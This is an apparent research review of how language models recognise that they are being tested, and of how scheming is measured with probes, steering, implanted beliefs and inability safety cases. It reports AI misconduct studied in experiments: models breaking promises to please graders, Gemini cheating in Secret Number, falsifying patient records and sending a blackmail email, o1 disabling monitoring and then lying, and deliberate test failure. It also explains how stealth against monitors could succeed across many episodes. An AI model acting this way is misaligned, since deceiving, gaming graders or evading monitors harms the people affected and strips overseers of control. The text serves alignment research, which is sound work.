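Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, argues that many probes detect a prompt's format. Benchmark questions often have four lettered options, which real users' prompts rarely do, so a probe can tell the two apart by their layout.

To check this, Devbunova built four sets of prompts and trained two probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The first probe learned only from benchmark questions and real users' requests, both in their usual form. The second learned from all four sets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

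| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in their usual format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a benchmark of conversations | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was clearly sensitive to layout. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without changing the layout, had almost no effect.

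Devbunova concludes from the second probe that activations contain a signal about evaluation, which a probe can learn once layout no longer distinguishes tests from real requests. But that probe may have learned to recognise the source of each prompt. All the real requests came from one collection, and Devbunova scored the probe on more prompts from the same four sets it had learned from. The probe also classified every opening line of a conversation as a test, which is suspicious because such lines give a model little reason to think it is being tested. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known collections of harmful requests as a test.

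Heidari and colleagues' probes are less prone to this problem because the two prompts in each pair have the same task and style. However, they acknowledge that their WildChat and MASK prompts still differ in topic, style and length, so a direction could separate those prompts by these differences instead of by what the probe is meant to detect.

The wording of the pairs strongly affects the result, even when the task is held fixed. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as real use, then built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware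 of tests or that they are less aware of them.

A correlation across four models is fragile, but Noël also found both signs in two other model families. The directions also depended on the wording. Directions built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, while those built with different wordings were about 68 degrees apart on average.

Noël also trained a classifier only on word counts from the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues had used. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in the test prompts. A probe could therefore score well on those prompts by detecting vocabulary alone, though this does not show that the earlier probes did so. The baselines of prompt length and special characters were too weak to reveal the problem.

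Picking the best of many layers inflates a score. When Noël corrected for this, the correlation with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues found fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. A stronger check would rebuild each direction with the "test" and "real use" labels shuffled, but Noël could not run it on all 15 models. On four models from another team's study, the scores from shuffled labels were 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published scores.

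Several experiments could help to tell whether a probe detects recognition of a test or only the look of a prompt.

| Experiment | If the probe detects format or topic | If it detects recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model an exam question with convincing evidence that a student needs help | The score stays near "test" | The score moves towards "real use" |
| Put strong evidence of a test in an ordinary-looking request | The score stays near "real use" | The score moves towards "test" |
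| Build the probe from many different wordings | The scores rank prompts differently | The scores rank prompts in much the same way |
| Try the probe on a benchmark unlike any used to build it | It fails | It works wherever the model recognises the test |

Researchers usually don't know when the model recognises a test, although the last row assumes they do. This also makes Devbunova's result harder to interpret. A question with four lettered options gives a model some reason to suspect a test, whoever wrote it. When the first probe classified rewritten requests as tests, it may have been wrong about what the model believed, or the rewriting may have led the model to believe they were tests, in which case the probe was right.

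### A model that marks its answers

To judge a probe, researchers need to know, for each prompt, whether the model recognised while answering that it was being tested. They cannot establish this from the source of the prompt or by asking the model afterwards. Donnelly and colleagues therefore made a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a property so that researchers can study that property.

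Researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The fine-tuned model began to add the sign, but also discussed at length whether it should. In a second round of training, the researchers taught it to keep adding the sign to its answers without mentioning evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. They could then check whether the model's activations before the sign appeared predicted it.

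How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt said only that the model was one of the company's. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt added that the model was being evaluated, and fell to zero when the prompt said the model was not being evaluated. Telling the model that it was deployed had much less effect. On MMLU's exam questions, the sign still appeared in 98.3% of answers, which is consistent with the model treating itself as both deployed and tested.

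Without such statements, the sign appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exams. It was common on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question, but slightly less common than usual where the original model had said it might be being evaluated. On agentic tasks it was rare, even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. The sign therefore seems to mean something closer to "this is a test question" than "somebody is testing me".

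Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to compare three families of methods. The first was linear probes, some built from contrasting prompts and others from reasoning in which the original model did or did not mention a test. The second was the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely later, so researchers can compare the weight on words about evaluation and words about deployment. The third was the activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all three on the original model, for which the sign had no special meaning.

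| Method | Best median AUROC across four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Linear probe built from the model's reasoning | 0.661 |
| Linear probe built from contrasting prompts | 0.56 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

None of the methods was reliable. The best linear probe reached 0.794 on WildChat and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two sets chosen to study evaluation awareness. The BBH figure is weak evidence of reliability, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" was enough to predict the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

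One of the contrasting-prompt probes appears to use the same 16 pairs as Heidari and colleagues. In their six models, those pairs gave a direction that separated WildChat from MASK. In the model organism, the direction did slightly worse than chance at predicting which WildChat prompts would get the sign, with an AUROC of 0.477. The two results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they are what we would expect if the direction tracks where prompts come from rather than whether a model believes it is being tested.

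Steering along the same direction worked better. On HarmBench, it raised the share of answers with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can thus be a poor guide to what a model has recognised but still change its output effectively. Perhaps strong steering produces a state that the model normally reaches in another way.

The activations may still contain the information despite these failures. Fine-tuning may have changed how the organism represents tests, which would make methods built on the original model work less well. The methods were also tried on only one organism. It should otherwise have been an easy case, since it relied on conspicuous clues and had been trained to reveal its conclusion. A model that completely hid its recognition of a test would probably be harder to read.

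### Probes on implanted facts

Probes for truth have a clearer target, because researchers can choose which facts to implant. In their study of the depth of implanted beliefs, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to models with implanted false facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. They did so whether the model had learned the claim from thousands of documents or had only read it in a prompt.

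But only the models trained on documents usually defended the claim when challenged. The probe detected that both kinds of model were treating the claim as true for the moment, but it did not detect how firmly they held it.

In a more demanding test, Slocum and colleagues used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false statements about these and 20 other facts, leaving out one fact at a time to test whether the probe classified it correctly. The probes identified most of the implanted false facts as false but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended.

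Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly knew the other claims were false. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect the probes picked up traces of this. The same caution applies to tests, since a model may represent a staged scenario differently just because the writing is odd.

### When a probe conflicts with speech or behaviour

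Suppose a probe indicates that the model in the online shop has recognised a test, but the model makes its backup without mentioning this. The probe reading was taken while the model was working, so it could help fill in a row of the access table that can't be filled in by questioning the model. A representationalist would also want to know whether the information influenced the backup, which the reading would not show.

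With current methods, a reading of a model's activations should only slightly change anyone's estimate of whether the model has recognised a test. The Jacobian Lens, for example, has a median AUROC of 0.717. If its readings follow bell curves of equal width whether or not the model has recognised a test, and the model recognises a test in 15% of conversations, a typical reading for a recognised test raises the probability from 15% to only about 20%. Under the same assumptions, a method with an AUROC of 0.95 would raise it to about 73%.

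Suppose a probe indicates that a model represents a shop as not real, but the model says that it is real. The model may be lying, or it may not have used the information when it answered. The probe may instead be responding to the layout of the prompt, or the model may only be accepting the shop as real for the purposes of its task. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief, or to find beliefs that vary with the circumstances. They want researchers to vary both the evidence and the practical stakes and observe how the model behaves, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on the stakes.

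Behaviour deserves more weight than a probe when the behaviour changes but the probe's score does not. Suppose a model reliably works more carefully whenever the prompt contains subtle signs of a test, yet the score stays the same. The model must be using those signs somehow, and the probe has failed to detect this.

Researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent is confident it is being monitored or doubts it but dreads being caught. They could use a probe to tell the two apart if its score rose and fell with the evidence of monitoring and stayed the same when only the penalty changed. The probe would first have to pass that check across many wordings and kinds of task, which no probe for recognising tests has yet done.

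## Testing whether a belief guides action

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model had registered that it was being tested, and a model can register something without using it. To find out whether a belief guides a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the belief, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. They have tried this by editing a model's chain of thought, by steering its activations, and by training it on documents that describe a different world. With all three methods, it is hard to change one belief without changing anything else.

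### Editing the reasoning

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used scenarios that tempt a model to act covertly, for example by lying to finish a task. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the experiment. The team took reasoning in which the model said it was being tested, removed those statements and had the model continue, repeating this until none remained. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When the team instead inserted such statements into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

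Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and removed similar sentences in eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. They measured the effects with Cohen's ω, which is 0 when two sets of results are the same. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is a medium one. Inserting the sentences had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing them at most 0.12.

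These results are closer to the earlier ones than they look, because the two studies used different scales. For a yes-or-no outcome in two groups of equal size, with rates p₁ and p₂ and an average rate of p̄:

ω = |p₁ − p₂| / (2 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄)))

A rise from 13% to 24% gives an ω of about 0.14, and a fall from 24% to 18% gives about 0.07. Both are only slightly above the largest effects in the open-weight models. The results still disagree somewhat, since most effects in those models must have been smaller than the largest. But if a model misbehaves about 20% of the time, even an ω of 0.06 means a change of almost five percentage points, which would matter a lot if the misbehaviour were sabotage.

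Part of the remaining difference may arise because models tend to make deleted remarks again. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, cut off the reasoning of Qwen3-32B just before a remark about being tested and let the model continue. It made the same kind of remark in 66% of the continuations. If a regenerated remark has the full effect of the original, deleting it once would reveal only about a third of that effect. Schoen and colleagues avoided this problem by resampling until the remarks were gone. But regeneration can't explain why inserting remarks had so little effect.

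Another explanation is that the effect of a remark depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri gave Qwen 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. It complied 57.3% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its abilities, such as whether it could follow instructions, and 25.2% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

To check whether the remarks caused this difference, the researchers took reasoning that didn't mention a test and replaced one sentence with a remark of their own. They tried 11 remarks, five about ability and six about safety, and compared each with the neutral "The user is testing me." Ten of the 11 changed compliance in the expected direction. Compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse.

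A study that treats all such remarks alike could therefore find a small average effect even if particular remarks had large ones. Schoen and colleagues counted a model as aware only if its output included something like "I'm being tested for honesty", so they mostly studied the kind of remark that makes models behave better.

It is less clear that remarks about ability and safety cancel out, because Zhuang and Aranguri compared them with a neutral remark rather than with no remark. In its ordinary runs, Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when it said nothing about a test, 42.6% when it mentioned only a test of ability, and 79.8% when it mentioned only a test of safety. Refusals may have been more common with either kind of remark because the requests that prompted the remarks were more obviously harmful.

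A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning the test in its text. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints more often when a prompt looked like a test. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The models still used more type hints in tests than in apparent deployment, with a gap of 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

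In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn suggests something similar about the experiment on covert actions. He says that removing the visible remarks may leave the hidden awareness in place, and that models may also have several goals at once. We can't tell from the type-hint models which of these is right, because their training rewarded a particular response to test-like prompts. They may have learned only a habit, like the digital organisms that behaved well whenever they were in the test environment.

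Editing a model's written reasoning to test a belief assumes that the belief affects behavior through that text. If the edit doesn't change the behavior, the belief may still affect it without going through the text. If the behavior does change, the inserted sentence may have worked as a hint, since "they are testing my ability to refuse" is close to an instruction.

The same doubt arises when researchers tell a model that it is being evaluated. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying this to the prompt. Bias fell in almost all the models, nearly disappearing in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversing direction in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that had only stopped favouring its own values would have shown almost no bias, so Gemini may have taken the note as a reason to lean the other way.

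### Steering the activations

Steering could in principle change a belief that a model never mentions. Hua and colleagues (2025) tried it on a model they had trained to write type hints in tests but not in deployment. They contrasted 16 pairs of prompts to find an activation direction for evaluation. Steering away from that direction made the model write code as though it were deployed, even when the prompt contained clues that the model was being tested. Heidari and colleagues later used the same pairs for their probes.

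Hua and colleagues took the direction from the model before they trained it to have this habit, so the direction couldn't simply represent the habit. This makes the result more convincing. But they created the link between tests and type hints themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary models behave differently when they recognise a test.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three open models without such a habit. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one request in each pair naming a plausible website and the other an obviously fake one, such as an address containing "mocktest". They trained a probe to recognise reasoning about being tested, then added or subtracted the probe's direction in the 800 places in the model's weights that most resembled it. This greatly changed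 how often the models' reasoning suggested that they were being tested. The table gives the figures for the harmful requests in HarmBench.

| Model | Before steering | Steered away from awareness | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 22.9% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.1% | 0.0% | 19.1% |

Steering had a less consistent effect on conduct. It did not significantly change how often the models complied with these requests or the paired ones. On harmful tasks that required tools, models steered towards awareness carried out more of the obviously hypothetical ones. On realistic tasks, the effect varied by model, and Qwen3 carried out twice as many when steered away from awareness.

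Both effects make sense if steering changed a belief. A model that takes a task to be hypothetical may see no harm in doing it, while one that no longer suspects its safety is being tested may be less careful. But steering changed at least two beliefs. The probe was trained only on passages about being tested, yet steering also changed how often the models took a scenario to be a simulation without real consequences. On the paired requests, QwQ did this 32.0% of the time before steering, 7.3% when steered away from awareness and 71.2% when steered towards it. If QwQ behaves differently after steering, we can't tell which belief is responsible.

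Steering can also change what kind of test a model mentions. Zhuang and Aranguri applied Hua and colleagues' direction to Qwen3-32B. Among the runs that mentioned a test, steering towards awareness raised the share that mentioned only a test of ability from 28.9% to 57.0%, and cut the share that mentioned only a test of safety from 43.9% to 19.4%. Some of this shift may come from a change in which runs mentioned a test at all. Reporting only that steering raised or lowered awareness would miss the shift, which could matter more for the model's behaviour.

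Claude Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned being tested. According to Hobbhahn, Anthropic used steering to suppress several features of the model's activations that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if it had been behaving well partly because it thought it was being tested.

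However, a model that no longer notices suspicious content may also miss the signs that a request is harmful or a document is forged. It could then behave worse even if its earlier good behavior did not depend on suspecting a test. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the steered model still spots forged documents when nothing suggests a test.

Researchers should also compare the results with those from steering along unrelated directions. Zhuang and Aranguri cite Read and colleagues' finding that unrelated directions sometimes suppressed awareness as effectively as directions built for that purpose. They also cite Aranguri and Bloom's finding that directions for suppressing awareness overlap with directions for what the user intends. A model steered to suppress awareness might therefore misbehave more because it has misjudged the user's intentions.

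### Training in a belief

A model may keep a promise because its developer wants honesty or because it expects a grader to reward honesty. We can't tell these motives apart as long as the developer and the grader agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training models to believe that the developer and the grader disagree. Fixing the belief lets us infer a model's aims from its choices, which is otherwise difficult because different pairs of beliefs and desires can lead to the same choice.

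In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model had responded, so the copies had no examples of model behaviour to imitate.

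The researchers could have put this information in the prompt, but a model might not believe it there or might see it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 read about a conflict between a grader and a user, decided it was a test, and sided with the user.

Each copy also needed to be given two opposed beliefs. In an early experiment, the researchers taught each model what just one party wanted. One of these models had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must favour the style too, and adopted it. The model was still trying to please the leadership, even though its choice looked like respect for EU law.

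The main experiment used versions of o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model can finish a coding task only by using a certain tool, but must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
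|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Log Falsification, the scenario about faked readings, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on, but its choices between the other parties changed relatively little.

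To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the three other sets of tasks, it was right about the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its aim less well. That may be so, but they could say this only because they already knew the right answer, which they would not know for a new model.

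All of this depends on the model being able to use the new belief wherever it needs it. In early trials, models could state the new fact when asked but often didn't use it in other tasks. The researchers changed the training to make the fact more prominent, but models still rarely recalled it in some settings.

Suppose a model recalls what the grader wants in a share r of its runs, and the belief changes its rate of broken promises by g in those runs. If the belief has no effect in the other runs, the measured gap is r × g. A gap of 16 percentage points, like that of the early o3, could come from a model that always recalls the belief but seldom acts on it (r = 1, g = 0.16), or from one that recalls it in a fifth of its runs and then nearly always acts on it (r = 0.2, g = 0.8). A tester would want to distinguish them because the second model could behave much worse in a setting that reminded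 it of the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the late version's larger gap arose because it had learned the documents better, or because it reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often. They concluded that neither could adequately explain the gap. Still, a model may recall only part of what it has learned. In one transcript, the late version remembered that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones, and it used single ones. Its reasoning shows no sign that it was aware of a conflict, so the transcript isn't good evidence that it puts the grader first.

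In another, more telling transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that it would be graded on whether the tests passed, and planned to make a promise and then break it. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

### How Gemini interprets contrived scenarios

In these experiments, researchers choose a belief and try to give it to a model. Google DeepMind instead looked at what Gemini makes of contrived scenarios when left alone. The researchers measured frame awareness, which means recognising that a scenario is not what it claims to be, whether the model takes it for a test, a puzzle, a game or a story. They used three publicly available environments:

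- ODCV-Bench has 40 tasks in which doing the job conflicts with ethics. In one, Gemini must make a clinic's patient records complete before an audit, but some of the data are missing. The researchers ran each task five times in each of two versions, for a total of 400 runs.
- In Secret Number, Gemini has 15 tries to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. It can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. There were 30 runs of each of two versions.
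- Agentic Misalignment resembles the blackmail scenario in Sutradhar and Roger's study, with an email agent that can use an executive's affair to avoid being wiped. There were 100 runs.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read Gemini's full reasoning and rated its frame awareness from 0 to 5. A score of 0 or 1 meant no or faint signs of awareness, and 2 or more meant clear awareness. It also rated how ethically Gemini had acted. The researchers reviewed many of the ratings by hand and found that GPT-5.4 gave similar ratings on a sample.

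Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in the runs with clear frame awareness as it did overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same environments. The researchers found that Gemini's behavior varied with what it took the scenario to be.

| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Example from its reasoning | Unethical actions, compared with Gemini's overall rate |
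|---|---|---|
| A trap | "This is a honeypot instruction" | Less often |
| A safety test | "This is a classic AI ethics test" | Less often, but still sometimes |
| A puzzle or test of ability | "a classic puzzle setup" | More often |
| A simulation | "I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation" | More often |

Most of the frame-aware runs fell under safety tests or puzzles, so the results for traps and simulations rest on fewer examples.

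Some runs don't fit neatly under any of these headings. The remark about a "classic AI ethics test" comes from a run in which Gemini later wrote, "Wait, is there an ethical trap here?" It manipulated the data anyway, writing "Oh my god, this is an incredibly clever puzzle!" In a blackmail run, Gemini drafted a threat to tell the executive's wife about the affair, called the prompt "a clear AI safety sandbox", and sent the email.

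The researchers say they have no direct causal evidence that Gemini's interpretation of a scenario affects what it does. Some of the link between puzzle interpretations and bad behaviour may also come from how they sorted the runs. When Gemini considered several interpretations, they told the judge to choose the one Gemini "effectively acted on". If Gemini mentioned both an ethics test and a puzzle and then falsified the data, the judge would probably have filed the run under puzzles, partly because of the falsification.

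But the judge also had to assess Gemini's ethics in light of how Gemini understood the task, as long as that understanding was plausible. That instruction should have made the judge more lenient when Gemini thought it was solving a puzzle, yet those runs still scored worse.

### Sincere confusion or an excuse

If Gemini sincerely believes that a scenario is a puzzle, its conduct is easier to defend, since writing a blackmail letter for a character in a story isn't wrong. But Gemini might treat the scenario as a puzzle because it already leans towards the forbidden action and needs a reason to take it.

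Google DeepMind doubts that the reasoning is an excuse. Researchers usually judge a model by whether it sent the blackmail email, so writing "this is a puzzle" in its hidden reasoning would not help it pass. The model would have reason to write a false excuse only if it expected that researchers might later read its reasoning and forgive it, and current models show little sign of planning that far ahead.

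This is a good reply to the suggestion that Gemini is trying to fool researchers, but people also make excuses to themselves. Hobbhahn describes something like this in o3, which seemed to want to solve its task and to know that it shouldn't lie, but sometimes argued its way to the conclusion that lying was fine in this case. After training against covert behaviour, a model occasionally cited the rule against covert actions as if it favoured lying, and then lied. Hobbhahn suspects that rewarding a model for results also rewards whatever reasoning leads to them, including motivated reasoning, but says the team had not studied this in detail. A model trained this way could produce excuses without intending them for anyone.

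The cheating in the Secret Number runs is hard to explain as confusion. The prompt explicitly describes the problem as a measure of algorithmic reasoning, so a model that took it for a test of ability was right. Both versions of the prompt also include the instruction "Do not cheat or hack the evaluation", and one lets the model give up by submitting −1. Gemini cheated somewhat less when it could give up, but it still often looked up the answer or bypassed the puzzle in another way. It understood the situation correctly, and nothing in that understanding justified cheating. Sincere confusion is more plausible in the blackmail scenario, because the plot is so contrived that a model could reasonably guess it was fiction.

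Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing what Gemini stands to gain while keeping the gaps in the data and the other signs of a contrived scenario the same. They could run the patient-records task as it is, then again with a note that the clinic will stay open whatever the audit finds. If Gemini called the task a puzzle much more often when the clinic's future depended on the audit, that would suggest it was making an excuse. OpenAI's work on o3 offers some precedent, since mentions of evaluation rose significantly over training only in the version of a scenario that rewarded the model for failing.

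Researchers could also test whether Gemini considers the scenario a puzzle before it discovers the missing data, by copying the conversation up to that point and asking in the copy whether the patients are real. If the answer is yes, but Gemini calls the scenario a puzzle once it finds that honest work will fail the audit, then either the discovery made the scenario look more contrived or Gemini called it a puzzle to justify falsifying the records.

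They could then remove the remark about a puzzle and resample the reasoning until the remark no longer appeared, as Schoen and colleagues did with remarks about tests. If Gemini falsified the records just as often, the remark was probably not the cause. Finally, they could give Gemini convincing evidence that the patients are real. If it had sincerely believed the task was a puzzle, it should stop falsifying records, but if it had been making excuses, it might well make another.

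## Whether uneven self-knowledge makes a model unable to scheme

Scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend, requires several correct beliefs at once. A model with uneven self-knowledge may therefore be unable to scheme, whatever its aims. For example, a model that mistakes real patients for characters in a puzzle may be too confused to do so.

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk about experiments at Apollo Research, Meinke says that a scheming model needs a goal it can pursue coherently. It also has to understand that its developers did not intend this goal, and that they are monitoring it closely enough to stop it if it pursues the goal openly. Finally, it has to conclude from these facts together that it should undermine the oversight.

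An agent that wants points has no reason to hide its shortcuts if it doesn't realise that its developer objects to them. If it knows that the developer objects but doesn't expect anyone to check, it will take shortcuts openly, and a monitor will see them. If it knows that the developer objects and that someone will check, it may still fail to connect the two facts, like Egan's friend, who knew that computers need electricity but tried to turn one on during a power cut.

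Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe how a developer could use such gaps in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They break the risk down as follows:

P(harm through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

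A developer who can show that a model almost certainly can't scheme doesn't need to know its goals. If there is a 1% chance that the model can scheme, the risk that it will is at most 1%, even if every model that could scheme would do so. This was a large part of the appeal of inability arguments in 2024, when Balesni and colleagues thought alignment science was too immature to support a core argument that a model able to scheme would not do so.

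The argument covers only plans that the model comes up with on its own. Somebody could still train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

The most detailed argument of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, reason roughly like this:

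1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person, which they put at the 95th percentile.
2. Current models lack at least one of these.
3. So current models could not cause severe harm even if they were misaligned.

The reason given for the claim about awareness is that a scheme has to suit the circumstances in which the model is running. The claim about stealth rests on a comparison with employees. Code review, security monitoring and similar checks have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If developers oversee models at least as closely, and models are like people in the relevant ways, a model would need similar skill to succeed.

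To test whether models have these abilities, Phuong and colleagues built 11 challenges for situational awareness and five for stealth. In the awareness challenges, an agent works on a simulated user's computer, where something about its own set-up prevents it from finishing a task. For example, it may need a disabled database tool or information that exists only in the logs of its earlier work. The agent has to discover the obstacle without being told about it.

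The stealth challenges give a model an official task, a secret second task and an automated monitor. In one, the model helps a person choose between two job applicants while secretly steering that person towards the weaker one. People with no assistant, or an honest one, almost always chose correctly. With a secretly hostile assistant, either a model or another person, they chose wrongly 35% to 56% of the time. The models had instructions to pursue the secret task, so the results concern their ability to do this, not their inclination.

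| | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of challenges | 11 | 5 |
| What counts as a pass | Success in at least 20% of attempts | Outperforming the better half of human volunteers |
| Most passes by one model | 3 | 2 |
| Passes at which the model counts as having the ability | 9 | 4 |

The safety case fails only if a model reaches both limits. None of the seven models came close, and four of the awareness challenges were never solved by any model. Three of the five stealth challenges were each passed by at least one model, but different models passed different ones.

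These scores are out of date, since they come from 2024 and 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Phuong and colleagues expected models to get better at situational awareness soon. In its late 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model was better at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates near 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

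### From failed tests to missing awareness

Even for the models that Phuong and colleagues tested, failing most of these challenges falls well short of showing a lack of basic awareness. One problem is that a pass depends on how often a model succeeds. A model that succeeds in 19% of its attempts fails the challenge, but it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Each model also had only 50 attempts, so even one with no successes could have a true success rate of about 7%, by the researchers' own method of calculating margins of error.

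Phuong and colleagues checked whether the 20% threshold mattered. With a threshold of 10%, the best model would have passed four awareness challenges, and with 40% it would have passed two. So the threshold made little difference to the verdict in 2025, although it will matter more for a model that passes seven or eight challenges.

Another problem is that the limit is based on how many challenges a model passes, regardless of which ones. When self-knowledge is uneven, that total is a poor guide to any particular belief. A model might overlook slow tools and limits on its output but know exactly how its developer monitors it. It could fail three challenges for reasons unrelated to scheming, and the safety case would still describe it as lacking basic awareness.

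The tests also show that some gaps in self-knowledge are easy to close. Models usually failed because they didn't notice an obstacle or didn't try to change their set-up. When Phuong and colleagues told them about the relevant settings, the models succeeded far more often. The researchers take this to confirm that the models lacked awareness, rather than the ability to act on it. That seems right, but it also means that adding one sentence to a prompt may be enough to make a failing model succeed.

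In an experiment that Meinke describes, Apollo Research told a model that its goal was to favour public transport. While working, the model came across planted messages in which its developers wrote that they cared more about general traffic, that they would shut the model off if it disobeyed, and that they had set up monitoring. Some models then disabled the monitoring before pursuing their goal. When questioned afterwards, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 usually admitted what they had done, but o1 kept lying in over 85% of cases.

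The team supplied both the goal and the facts, so the experiment shows only that some models could combine them. It doesn't show that a model would develop such a goal or notice the monitoring by itself. But agents read a lot of files, and agents that work inside an AI company may well read about its monitoring as part of their job. An access table needs a separate row for what a model can use just after reading such a file.

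A model might also fail the tests on purpose. Phuong and colleagues took no precautions against this, which they list as a limitation. Balesni and colleagues point out that when a test measures an ability that deliberate failure requires, a low score can't be used to argue that the model lacked the awareness to fail on purpose. That argument would be circular, because it relies on the score being accurate to show that the score is accurate.

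Researchers can also check for deliberate failure by reading the model's reasoning, training it on examples of good performance, or looking for a new model that does unexpectedly worse than its predecessors. Deliberate failure is an unlikely explanation for the 2025 results, because seven models from four companies would all have had to hide their ability on the same four challenges.

### Five facts that are each available half the time

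Suppose an agent has an unwelcome aim and needs to know five facts to pursue it successfully: that its developer objects to the aim, that the developer would stop it, that it is in real use, that a monitor is reading its actions, and that a certain action would further the aim. Suppose also that it can use each fact in half of its episodes, independently of the others.

If each of the five facts is independently available in half of the agent's episodes, all five are available together in (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, of them, about 3%. A tester who watched a few episodes would probably conclude that the agent was too confused to scheme. But the chance that all five are available together at least once in 100 episodes is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%.

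Companies run far more than 100 episodes. Even if the agent could use each of the five facts only a tenth of the time, it could use all five together in about ten episodes out of a million. So an agent that is unable to scheme in almost every episode may still be able to scheme in a few.

The 3% figure assumes that the five facts become available independently. A single clue, such as a file about monitoring, could make all five available together in as many as half of the episodes.

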